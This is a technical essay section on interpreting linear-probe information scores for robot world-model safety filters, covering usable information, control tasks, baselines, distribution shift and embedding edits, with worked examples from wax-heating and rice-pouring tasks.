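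Accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 are the same for the three-level probe and the constant probe, because neither ever outputs more than 0.5. Yet the three-level probe picks out 200 frames of which 35% are unsafe, compared with fewer than 4% of the rest, and a filter with a lower threshold could use this difference. Class weights make the difference visible in balanced accuracy and F1. They also reduce accuracy to below the constant probe's and make the information score much worse, although the order of the frames does not change.

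The overconfident probe has the highest accuracy in the table but a negative information score. Each of its 50 errors adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, and these errors alone bring the average loss above the label entropy. Temperature scaling lowers the probe's confidence to 95%, which matches its accuracy, and raises the score to 0.39 without changing any decisions.

AUC is 0.79 in four of the five rows. It depends only on the order of the logits, so bad calibration doesn't affect it, but it also doesn't reflect a real difference between the three-level probe and the rescaled overconfident one. 86% of the frames that the overconfident probe flags are unsafe, compared with 45% of the frames in the three-level probe's top group.

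For tuning a filter's threshold, AUC and the error rates at the chosen threshold are more useful than the information score. The information score is better suited to measuring what an embedding reveals, because it accounts for the base rate. Belinkov asks what a raw probe result of 87.8 should be compared with, and lists majority baselines and upper limits among researchers' answers. An information score of 0 marks the baseline. The maximum of 1 is less helpful as an upper limit, since no probe can reach it when the sensor data don't fully determine the label.

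Torroba Hennigen and colleagues sensibly estimate the label entropy from held-out data, but a small test set may have a different base rate of unsafe cases than the training set, which can distort the score. If the rate is 10% in training and 20% in testing, a probe that has learned only the training base rate has a cross-entropy of 0.545 nats per frame. The label entropy is 0.500, so the probe's score is −0.09.

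### A lower bound on what the embedding reveals

Let p(y|e) be the true probability of label y given embedding e, and q(y|e) the probability that the probe outputs. Averaged over all examples, the probe's cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−E[log q(Y|E)] = −E[log p(Y|E)] + E[log(p(Y|E)/q(Y|E))]

The first part is the conditional entropy H(Y|E), the uncertainty about the label that would remain after perfect use of the embedding. The second part, D, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x,

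−D = E[log(q/p)] ≤ E[q/p] − 1 ≤ 0

so D is never negative. Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|E), and H(Y|E) equals the cross-entropy minus D. Therefore

I(Y; E) = H(Y) − cross-entropy + D ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy

Dividing by H(Y) gives the information score on the right, so the score is a lower bound on the fraction of the label's entropy that knowing the embedding removes.

In *The IM Algorithm* (2003), Barber and Agakov derived this inequality for noisy communication channels, where they wanted to adjust the sender so that more information gets through. In one example, a base station receives overlapping signals from several mobile phones and has to recover the bit each phone sent. Their decoder applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the received signal plus a constant, so it is a linear probe. With a world model, the encoder replaces the channel and stays frozen, so only the decoder is trained.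 The bound is exact only if the decoder's probabilities equal the true ones. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the gap as the same expected divergence D.

Kim and colleagues use the bound to estimate how much an observation reveals about the safety label. The step from embedding to observation is legitimate because an encoder cannot add information about the label:

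H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; O)

The score is only a lower bound on the information the embedding carries about the label, so a low score doesn't show that the embedding carries little. Consider an embedding with two entries, each independently and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and call a case unsafe when the two have the same sign. The embedding then determines the label and carries 0.693 nats about it. But the best linear probe outputs 0.5 for every case and scores 0, because the safe and unsafe cases lie on opposite diagonals of a square and no weighted sum of the entries separates them.

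In the wax task, the infrared image determines the label, so the true fraction is 1, but the probe on the infrared embedding scored 0.801. The encoder, the linear form of the probe and the small data set together account for this gap. Nobody knows the true fraction for the colour camera, and there is no reason to expect the same gap there.

Two lower bounds also do not show which true quantity is larger. Scores of 0.30 for one encoder and 0.20 for another are compatible with true fractions of 0.35 and 0.90. Ranking the encoders would require an upper bound on one of the true fractions. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* gives an upper bound of the same family, but computing it requires the probability density of the embeddings for each label, which is much harder to obtain than a classifier.

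A better probe has a smaller D and a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues argue for powerful probes on this basis in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). But a larger probe needs more data before its held-out loss improves.

If a score falls when an entry or a sensor is added, the probe has become worse, since extra input cannot remove information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) tested the probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which models each class as a Gaussian distribution, and found that its estimates sometimes fell as entries were added and that some were negative. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and gave each set of entries the best score achieved by any of its subsets. For a robot with two cameras, this means giving the pair at least the score of the better camera. The subset should be chosen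 using validation data, because the highest of many noisy test scores tends to be too high.

Scores can be negative because the bound holds for any q, however bad. Barber and Agakov omitted a few runs with negative bounds from one of their plots for clarity. A negative score usually results from overconfidence, class weights or a shift in the base rate. It isn't evidence against the embedding, since mutual information is always at least 0. Researchers should still report negative scores unchanged, because replacing them with 0 before averaging over several splits would bias the average upwards.

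The inequality holds for averages over the whole population, so the score on a finite set of test frames can also exceed the true information by chance.

### Usable information

As an estimate of mutual information, the score has an unknown error in a known direction. There is another quantity that it estimates much more directly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the observation that an encrypted message contains all the information of the original, but only for a reader with unlimited computing power. They therefore define information relative to a set V of allowed predictors:

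H_V(Y|E) = the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V reaches with the embedding

H_V(Y) = the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in V reaches without it

I_V(E → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|E)

If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V consists of the linear probes, H_V(Y) is the label entropy, because a probe with zero weights can output any constant probability. The information score of the best linear probe is then exactly I_V(E → Y)/H(Y), which does not include the unknown D.

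Xu and colleagues require that a predictor may always ignore its input, and linear probes satisfy this by setting their weights to zero. It follows that usable information is never negative, and that it is zero when the embedding and the label are independent. A negative score therefore always comes from imperfect fitting or from the test sample. A held-out score usually lies somewhat below the usable information, since a probe fitted on limited data is not quite the best one in its class. Apart from sampling error, the quantities line up as

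held-out score × H(Y) ≤ I_V(E → Y) ≤ I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; O)

Computation can increase usable information. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information but makes its content usable, and an encoder can do the same for pixels. This explains the improvement with depth that Alain and Bengio measured. It also means that a low value for the embedding implies even less about the image than before.

Linearly usable information gives a meaningful comparison between encoders if the question is how well a linear readout works. With enough data, a linear readout will predict the label better from the encoder that has more of this information. The ranking may change with a different type of predictor. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out that a strongly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low linearly usable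 information, and that two representations that differ for a restricted predictor may be equivalent for a more flexible one.

The same framework covers probes for continuous quantities. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained. The figures of 89 and 90% from *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* therefore correspond to information scores for positions and angles.

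Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for finite samples. If every log-probability lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the estimate from N independent examples is within

4R + 2B √(2 log(1/δ)/N)

of the true value, where R measures how flexible the set of predictors is. The theorem concerns the loss on the data used for fitting, so R has to account for overfitting. For probing, the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. With 1,000 independent examples, outputs limited to between 0.1 and 99.9%, and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 1.19 nats, more than any binary label contains. Held-out data and an estimate of the sampling error give a much better idea of the uncertainty.

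### The wax and rice scores

Kim and colleagues measured these information scores on the real robot. The added sensor is the infrared camera for wax and the touch sensor for rice.

| Task | Colour camera | Added sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Rice | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |

On wax, the colour probe had an accuracy of 0.870 and a balanced accuracy of 0.626. If a tenth of the test frames were overheated, these figures would mean that the probe recognised about a third of them and raised a false alarm on 7% of the others. Like the three-level probe on the invented data, the colour probe had an accuracy near the base rate but an information score clearly above zero. The infrared probe had an accuracy of 0.969, and the probe with both cameras had an accuracy of 0.979.

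Kim and colleagues recommend the information score partly because it separates the sensors more widely than accuracy does, by 0.58 against 0.10 on the wax. Most of this advantage comes from where each score places its zero. About 10.2% of the frames in their 40 evaluation trajectories are unsafe, so always answering "safe" would be wrong on 10.2% of them. The colour probe was wrong on 13.0% of test frames and the infrared probe on 3.1%. If the test frames had the same share of unsafe cases, the colour probe would have made 27% more errors than the constant answer and the infrared probe 70% fewer. Accuracy measured against the constant answer would then separate the sensors more widely than the information score does. The better reason for using the information score is that it gives credit for probabilities that never cross 0.5.

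The scores also show how much each sensor adds to the other. Almudévar and Ortega define conditional usable information as how much the best achievable cross-entropy falls when a predictor with one input is given a second. By this measure, adding infrared to the colour camera provides 0.632 of the label entropy (0.853 − 0.221), and adding the colour camera to infrared provides 0.052. On rice, adding touch to the colour camera provides only 0.006.

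That last number would be a poor reason to leave out the touch sensor. A colour score of 0.962 is plausible only if the label describes the present frame, because full and empty bottles look the same on camera until the first grain falls. Once grains are on the table, the camera image shows them and touch adds almost nothing. The touch sensor's own score of 0.221 may come mostly from whether the bottle is full. If a tenth of the frames show a spill and half of the bottles are empty, the unsafe share is 20% for full bottles and zero for empty ones. Predicting from the bottle's contents alone would then give a score of (0.325 − 0.250)/0.325 = 0.23. The true share of spill frames may differ, so the close match could be a coincidence.

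The wax scores come from only four test trajectories, compared with 65 for the rice split. For the three-level probe, the gain over the base rate varies between frames with a standard deviation of 0.41 nats. With 1,000 independent frames, the standard error of the probe's information score would be 0.04. If four trajectories are worth about eight independent frames, as in the previous section's illustration, the standard error would be 0.44, twice the colour camera's score of 0.221. The wax frames may be less alike than this assumes, but even the first decimal of that score is doubtful, and the third is meaningless. The score cannot be distinguished from the 0.15 that Kim and colleagues report for a colour-only model trained to reconstruct infrared images.

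We can be more confident about which camera scores higher than about either score, because both probes are tested on the same four trajectories and some of the error cancels. But if the cameras were equally informative, one or the other would still win on all four trajectories by chance one time in eight. The result has stronger support from the fact that the label comes from the infrared camera, and from the simulated hot-plate vehicle, which shows a similar gap over 400 test trajectories. Scoring all 40 wax trajectories by cross-validation would reduce the standard error by a factor of about three. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole trajectories, because resampling frames would treat near-copies as independent evidence.

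### Two published figures to recheck

The first version of the paper by Kim and colleagues gives the gap between infrared and colour in the simulation as 0.73 nats. A binary label has an entropy of at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, so one sensor cannot provide 0.73 nats more information about it than another. The figure is the difference between two information scores, 0.909 − 0.182 = 0.727, so it is a unitless fraction of the label entropy.

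The gap in nats must be considerably smaller, and the published accuracies give an upper bound. The colour probe in the simulation had an accuracy of 0.864 and a balanced accuracy of 0.738, so its error rates on safe and unsafe frames add up to 2 × (1 − 0.738) = 0.524. The overall error rate of 0.136 is the average of these two rates, weighted by each class's share of the frames, so it is at least 0.524 times the share of the rarer class. The rarer class therefore makes up at most 26% of the frames, which limits the label entropy to 0.573 nats and the gap to about 0.42 nats.

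The other figure is an F1 score for the wax model's rollouts. Kim and colleagues gave the colour-only model five steps of history, let it predict 16 steps ahead without further images, and applied the filter's own failure classifier to the predicted latent states. They report an F1 of 0.899 and call the classification relatively accurate. Of all cases, 75.1% were safe and classified as safe, 14.8% were false alarms, 8.3% were failures that the classifier caught and 1.9% were failures it missed. These shares give the reported F1, up to rounding, only if "safe" is the positive class.

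If "safe" is the positive class, always answering "safe" gives an F1 of 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of safe cases. Here s is 0.899, so always answering "safe" scores about 0.947 without using the images or the actions. F1 was the metric chosen to evaluate the model, which scored lower, at 0.899 (the match with s is a coincidence).

The colour model's rollouts still have some value for predicting failures. The classifier caught 81% of the failures, and its balanced accuracy is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for always answering "safe". However, 64% of its warnings are false alarms. With "unsafe" as the positive class, its F1 is 0.50, compared with 0 for always answering "safe" and 0.87 for the model that also receives infrared images. The published F1 scores use "safe" as the positive class, which makes the difference between the two models look much smaller (0.899 and 0.986).

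## What a high score shows, and the controls it needs

Suppose a linear probe for heat scores 0.8 on new trajectories. This shows that, on data like the test data, a fixed weighted sum of the entries in the frozen encoder's output vector predicts the heat label well. The observation must also have contained that information. The score doesn't show that training made the world model encode heat, or that the model uses heat to predict what happens next. Before drawing either conclusion, we have to test several other explanations for the score, which need different controls.

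### Control tasks

Testing on held-out data catches a probe that memorises single examples, but not one that memorises features shared by the training and test data. Words recur across sentences, so language researchers met this problem early. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. For a control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

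The linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. The linear probe's control accuracy is also uncomfortably high, because it means a linear probe can learn most of an arbitrary assignment of labels to words. Hewitt and Liang lowered it to 64.0% by restricting the weight matrix to rank 10, which reduced real-task accuracy by only 0.2 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit probe complexity, did not reliably improve the selectivity of nonlinear probes. A linear probe for a binary label has a single weight vector, so its rank can't be reduced, and the practical options are a stronger L2 penalty or a shorter input vector.

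A control task for a robot needs something that recurs across trajectories, as words do across sentences. In the wax task, a researcher could divide the arm's height into 20 bands and label two of them "unsafe" at random. Every trajectory passes through many of the same bands, so a probe can learn which bands are unsafe in training and apply this in testing. If the probe scores well on several random labelings, it can fit almost any pattern over arm height, so it may have fitted the real label that way.

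Another control tests for leakage between the training and test data by giving each whole trajectory a random label. A probe cannot predict the random label of a trajectory it has never seen, so a score significantly above chance means that frames from the same trajectory are in both sets.

For rare hazards, selectivity should be calculated from information scores instead of accuracies. If 10% of frames are unsafe, always answering "safe" is right 90% of the time on both the real and the control task, so selectivity can be at most ten points. The colour probe on the wax had an accuracy of 87.0%, which would be lower than that of such a control, even though its information score was 0.221.

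There is good reason to doubt that control accuracy measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated the part-of-speech experiment on GPT-2, once with its trained weights and once with all weights reset to random values. They also tested a method without a separate probe, in which a learned prefix prompts the language model to give the tag.

| Readout | Real task, trained | Real task, random weights | Control task, trained | Control task, random weights |
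|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe's capacity. It fell for all three readouts when the network's weights were reset, because the control task relies on recognising the word, and the trained network makes words easier to recognise. The two controls also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, yet with random weights it barely beats always naming the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

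Selectivity is therefore useful for choosing between probes on the same vector, but much less useful for comparing encoders. If an encoder captures the arm's height precisely, a probe on it will do well on the height-band control and get a low selectivity, even though nothing is wrong with the encoder. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect between two layers of ELMo. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy on the real task but a selectivity 5.4 points lower, and they suggest that word identity was easier to read there.

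### The same probe on simpler inputs

Sometimes the label is so easy to predict from the raw input that a high score is not evidence that the encoder helped. If white rice spills onto a dark table, a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses may be enough to detect it. Fitting the same kind of probe to the raw pixels tests for this, but only if the two probes are comparable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so a linear probe on all of them will overfit a few hundred attempts and score badly whatever the image shows.

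A result in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how misleading the comparison can be. The paper probed networks that had learned to predict fluid simulations. In one simulation, of a turbulent layer of gas, the probe had to recover the total internal energy, which is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole volume. Pressure is one of the network's inputs, yet a linear regression on the raw inputs reached a correlation of only 0.32 with the true energy, while the probe on the network's vectors reached 0.83.

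However, the probe applies the same few weights at every grid point and sums the results, whereas the regression fits a separate weight for every variable at every point. With shared weights, a probe on the raw inputs would need only one non-zero weight, 1.5 on the pressure, to give the current energy exactly (the target was the energy one step later, presumably a similar number). The baseline is therefore low because the regression has so many weights to fit, and the gap between 0.83 and 0.32 is weak evidence of what the network computed. For a robot's camera, a fair baseline pools the pixels the same way as the embedding, or compresses them to the same number of entries, for example with principal components fitted on the training data.

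Joint positions can also reveal a label. In the rice task, suppose that full and empty bottles go through the same tilts, that every full bottle spills once it has passed a certain angle, and that a tenth of the frames are unsafe. If half the bottles are empty, a fifth of the frames come after that angle, and half of those are unsafe. A probe whose only input is whether the arm has passed the angle should output 0.5 for these frames and 0 for all others. Its cross-entropy is 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139 nats, and its information score is (0.325 − 0.139)/0.325 = 0.57. Under these assumptions, the arm's position alone accounts for more than half of the label's entropy, without any information about the bottle or the rice.

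The colour probe scored 0.962 on this task, so on the same assumptions it must have used something besides the arm. The wax probe's score of 0.221, however, could come largely from the arm's height and hardly at all from the look of the wax, because operators lift the pan when the wax gets hot and the camera shows how high the pan is. Fitting a probe on the height alone would test this and takes minutes. The number to report is then how much the score rises when the embedding is added to the joint positions, which is the conditional usable information that Almudévar and Ortega define.

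Recorded actions can also inflate a probe's score. An operator who starts to raise the pan has probably just seen the wax melt, so a probe that receives the command may score well by using the operator's judgement of the scene rather than the encoder's features.

The last of these baselines uses the encoder's architecture with random weights. Random networks keep much of their input in a form that a probe can read. The linear probe on the randomised GPT-2 named 38.8% of the tags correctly, about three times the majority rate. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained a recurrent world model to predict a version of the game Flappy Bird from simulated distance readings. When the training loss contained only prediction, the game features that Zahorodnii tracked for comparison were no easier to decode from the model's hidden state than from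 an untrained network's.

An untrained encoder is the right baseline for testing whether training made the label readable. This comparison matters less to an engineer who only needs a working readout, since a safety filter can use a random encoder's vectors if they separate safe from unsafe states. In models built like DINO-WM, the image encoder's training ended before the world model's began, so any advantage over random weights comes from DINOv2's training on general images.

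Every baseline is an estimate, so subtracting it adds its error to the probe's. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found this problem with probes meant to detect whether a language model had seen a set of test questions during training. Such a probe will use anything that separates the suspect texts from the reference texts, so Braun requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the texts. On deliberately contaminated models, the standard deviation of the correction for surface differences across data splits was 1.3 to 1.56 times that of the random-label results. Once Braun included this variation, the study's only significant p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

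The problem can only be worse with four test trajectories, as in the wax task. A researcher who resamples trajectories for a confidence interval should therefore refit both the probe and the baseline each time and check how much the difference between their scores varies.

### Stronger readouts and fine-tuning

If a larger readout or fine-tuning the encoder on the label improves a mediocre linear score, the encoder may already have contained the information, or the extra training may have created it.

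Internò and colleagues designed PhyIP to separate these cases. The method fits one linear readout to a frozen network, applies it with the same weights at every time step, and tests it on simulations whose physical parameters lie outside the training range. One of their networks was a 109-million-parameter transformer trained to predict orbits. The table shows how well the readouts recovered the gravitational force over 50 test sets.

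| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout on raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| PhyIP | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Separate linear readout for each time step | 0.96 | 12.1% |
| Nonlinear readout, frozen network | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of all layers | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Someone who had tested this network only by full fine-tuning would have concluded that it contained no information about gravity. Internò and colleagues traced the collapse to the deeper layers, where fine-tuning had weakened the encoding of speed and radius but not mass. They blame much of the damage on the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every example had the same star mass. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy the information it is supposed to measure, though a broader data set might have done less harm.

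The PhyIP paper groups nonlinear readouts with fine-tuning as "invasive" methods, but the table doesn't support treating them alike. The nonlinear readout came within 0.03 of PhyIP's correlation and had a slightly lower average error, and it cannot damage a frozen network. It can, however, learn to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the encoder, which is the problem control tasks address. The separate readouts for each time step raise a related issue, since they give the probe the time as an extra input. Fitting one safety probe for each phase of a pour would likewise give the probe the phase.

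A high score after fine-tuning can also mislead. On a simulated supernova, none of the networks predicted the gas well, and the linear readouts reached correlations of only about 0.2, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error to 18%. The fine-tuned network may still be useful, since the test environments were new to it, but its score describes a network that has been trained on energy and doesn't show what the original network had learned.

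Internò and colleagues also derive a condition under which a linear readout ought to work. The quantity to be recovered is the change in a physical property over one time step, and the expected squared error of the best readout satisfies

error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

where ε is the network's own prediction error, K measures how strongly the property curves as a function of the physical state x, Δt is the time step, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A network that predicts well should then make smooth, nearly linear properties easy to read.

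The derivation gives some reason to expect a good world model to encode positions and speeds, but it doesn't extend to the wax. It assumes that the property is a smooth function of a state the network receives. A safe/unsafe label jumps at its threshold, so it isn't smooth, and the temperature of wax is not a function of its colour image. A model could predict the colour images almost perfectly and still encode almost nothing about temperature.

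### Correlates of danger

A probe can pass all these controls and still depend on something that merely accompanied danger in the recordings. If safe and unsafe frames are equally common, and a lamp on the hotplate is lit in 95% of the unsafe frames and 5% of the safe ones, a probe that uses only the lamp has a cross-entropy of 0.199 nats and an information score of 0.71. In a kitchen where the lamp is lit equally often in safe and unsafe frames, the same probe has a cross-entropy of 1.52 nats and a score of −1.20. Testing the probe on trajectories from the first kitchen would not expose its dependence on the lamp.

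To find such a dependence, one has to change either the suspected cue or the hazard while holding the other fixed. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) changed the cue and held the hazard fixed in simulation. OpenVLA is a policy rather than a world model, and it maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. They froze it and fitted a linear probe to one layer's activations, with the steps shortly before a failure as the positive class.

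In the main test, a black rectangle covered part of the image, which cut the robot's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes. Within the failed episodes, the probe separated the last 15 steps before failure from the other steps with an AUC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the policy's actions vary when the image is slightly disturbed had an AUC of 0.496, no better than chance. Without refitting, the same probe had an AUC of only 0.689 on failed episodes in which the camera image was shifted around instead of covered.

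Mahato and Ren also tested a much cruder readout, the direction from the average activation of successful episodes to that of failed ones. Its AUC was 0.654 with the rectangle and 0.635 with the shifted image. When they included successful episodes in the shifted-image test, this readout scored 0.731 and the fitted probe 0.725. The fitted probe's large advantage with the rectangle therefore almost entirely disappeared with the shifted image, which suggests that most of it came from features specific to the rectangle setting. The remaining signal is above chance, but Mahato and Ren point out that it could come from general image quality or progress through the task.

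Even the 0.689 was measured on episodes with the same tasks, random seed and starting states as those used to fit the probe, so the test episodes were not independent and the probe may have benefited from familiar scenes. There was also no probe on the images themselves for comparison, so we can't tell whether the activations add anything to what the pixels provide.

A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so there were no positive cases and the AUC is undefined. A shift test needs a disturbance strong enough to cause some failures but weak enough that some episodes still succeed.

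The same experiments show that AUC is a poor guide to whether a probe would make a usable alarm. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed episodes, the best probe still raised 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed episode. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes in the main comparison, but most robot operators would still switch off an alarm that sounded this often.

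A probe's score can drop under a shift for several reasons. The probe may have relied on a correlate of the label, the disturbance may have damaged the information in the image, or it may have moved the encoder's vectors so that the old boundary no longer fits. Refitting the probe on part of the shifted data helps to distinguish these causes. If the new probe scores well, the information survived and the old weights depended on the original conditions. If it also scores badly, the shift probably removed the information or made it harder to read. Pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard give clearer evidence where a laboratory can build them.

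### Removing and editing the probe's direction

An encoder can carry information that no later computation uses. To test whether a world model uses the information a probe has found, researchers alter the encoder's output vector and check whether the model's behavior changes.

One way is to delete the information. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, the experimenter takes the probe's weight vector w and removes from each embedding e its component along w:

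e′ = e − (e·w/‖w‖²) w

After the projection, w·e′ is zero for every input, so the original probe gives every frame the same probability. If the probe was fitted to standardised entries, the projection has to be done in the standardised space and the result converted back. The model then runs on the altered embeddings. If its predictions of overheating get worse, they depended on the deleted part.

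Projecting out a linear probe's direction once usually leaves some information about the label in the embedding. Suppose an embedding has two entries, each with mean +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in the first entry and 2 in the second. If both classes are equally common, the best linear probe has weights in the ratio 4 to 1 and is right 87% of the time. After its direction is removed, a new probe is still right 64.5% of the time. This happens because the best direction for separating two classes generally differs from the direction between their averages, so removing it leaves part of the difference between the averages.

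Iterative nullspace projection therefore repeats the procedure, fitting a new probe and removing its direction until no linear probe does better than the base rate. In the example, the second round removes the only remaining dimension, which held all the information left in the embedding. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions, but each round can still remove unrelated information.

The fitted direction also rarely represents only the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that a probe gives weight to other features even in a setting made as favourable as possible to learning only the intended concept. In the wax task, arm height helps to predict heat, so a probe will give it some weight. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some information about arm height, the model's predictions get worse, and the experimenter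 wrongly concludes that the model was using heat.

A null result is just as hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that a network may use information even if deleting it leaves behaviour unchanged, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same output by another route. For comparison, an experiment of this kind should at least delete an equal number of random directions, and the directions of a few properties that ought not to affect the behaviour.

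The alternative to deleting the information is to change it. Adding αw to an embedding raises the probe's logit by α‖w‖², so moving a frame from a logit of −3 to +3 requires α = 6/‖w‖² and shifts the embedding by 6/‖w‖. A probe trained with a heavy weight penalty has a small ‖w‖, so the shift is large and may produce a vector unlike any the encoder outputs. Activation patching reduces this risk by replacing a safe frame's component along w with that of a real overheated frame, so at least the value along that direction occurs in practice.

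In the best-known experiment of this type, published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello and used nonlinear probes to recover the position of the discs from its activations. They then altered the activations until the probes indicated a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to ones that were mostly legal on that board. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes also work if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent, rather than by color. Shifting activations along these linear directions also changes the predicted moves.

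For a safety label, a change in the world model's predictions is stronger evidence than a change in the output of a filter's failure classifier. The classifier takes the latent state as input, so if it weights that state much as the probe does, the edit will necessarily change its output, which shows only that the two classifiers agree. A more informative test edits the state once, lets the world model predict the next several seconds, and checks whether the predicted future shows the pan overheating.

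In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) set this kind of standard for a simulation of two colliding discs. Their recurrent model has a 192-entry hidden state and receives numerical positions and speeds, not images. They changed the hidden state once, as if one disc had a different velocity, then had the model predict the next 12 steps without correction. The predictions had to match the simulator's altered trajectory and do better than those made with no edit, random edits or edits aimed at the wrong target.

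Edits confined to four dimensions were enough for velocity, but edits to position failed the specificity controls. Liu and Chen took their directions from differences between the hidden states of original and altered runs, not from a probe's weights, so their success does not show that probe directions would work. They also do not claim that the model stores velocity in those four dimensions, because the effect of an edit quickly spread through the rest of the hidden state.

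Liu and Chen cite two other studies from 2026 that did use probe directions. Zhang used them to alter the predictions of two reinforcement-learning world models, and Alam used them to shift the physical-plausibility judgements of VideoMAE, a video network. In Liu and Chen's view, such results show that physical information can be read and steered, but not that a model can generate the intended future from an edited state.

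*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a careful way to edit a robot policy's hidden state. A sparse autoencoder expresses the state as a combination of many features, most of them inactive. The experimenter scales a few features and adds only the resulting change to the original state, so whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place. The experimenter then measures the effect on the robot's behaviour over a whole run. In a world model with a safety filter, the experimenter could similarly count how often the edit makes the filter intervene.

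These edits all concern recurrent models, policies or video networks of another type. Edits are harder to check in joint-embedding world models, which like DINO-WM predict future embeddings instead of pixels, because there may be no decoder to show how an edit changed the predicted scene. *Do-JEPA* (2026) studies interventions in such models, on the premise that intervening can identify causes that passive observation cannot, but it does not try to recover causal variables from pixels. Shifting a trained model's embeddings along a safety probe's direction would be a different experiment. In DINO-WM, the experimenter would also have to choose which patches to shift, because a probe on the average of 196 patch vectors does not indicate which ones should change.

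### Probes in the training loss

If a probe shows that a model encodes a hazard poorly, an obvious remedy is to train the model until the probe does better. Zahorodnii did this with the Flappy Bird model, adding the squared error of linear probes to its training loss:

L = L_pred + λ Σ (W r − f)²

Here r is the recurrent state, f contains true features of the game, such as the bird's height, speed and angle, W is the probe's weight matrix, and λ is the weight on the probe's loss. The gradient with respect to r includes the term 2λWᵀ(Wr − f), so training moves the recurrent state towards values from which W predicts f accurately.

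Adding the probe term with λ = 64 also improved the model's prediction of the next observation, to about the level of a model twice its size without the term. Training became more stable too. Of the networks with 256 recurrent units, 62.5% finished 500 epochs without diverging when trained with the term, compared with 10% without it. The three features in the loss became easier to decode, and so did others that were not in it.

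After the change, the probe no longer works as an independent test, because a high score for the bird's height shows that training with the new loss worked rather than what prediction alone produces. A fresh probe on new games would still confirm that the height can be read, which may be all an engineer needs, but it can't support any claim about what the model would have encoded without the change. A similar limit applies to the wax model, because the loss of its safety classifier shaped its encoder.

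The problem affects only the parts of the model that the probe term's gradient reaches. Zahorodnii first trained the network that compresses each observation, then froze it, so the probe term never changed its embeddings, and a probe on them would still be an independent test. A fair test of the recurrent state needs a label that was not in the loss. Even that test is only partly independent if the label is closely related to one that was in the loss. For example, training a model to encode the bird's height and speed will also make it easier to predict whether the bird is about to hit the ground.

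## What a low score shows, and how to find the cause

A low information score shows that one probe, fitted to one set of labels, could not predict the hazard from one kind of vector. Five problems can cause this, and they need different repairs. For example, if the encoder discards information that the colour camera already records, adding a thermal camera is an expensive way to fix the problem.

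| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| There are too few labels | Learning curve: refit the probe on growing numbers of trajectories | The held-out loss is still falling at the largest number |
| The vector holds the information, but not in a linearly readable form | Small nonlinear probe on the same vectors | The nonlinear probe scores clearly higher |
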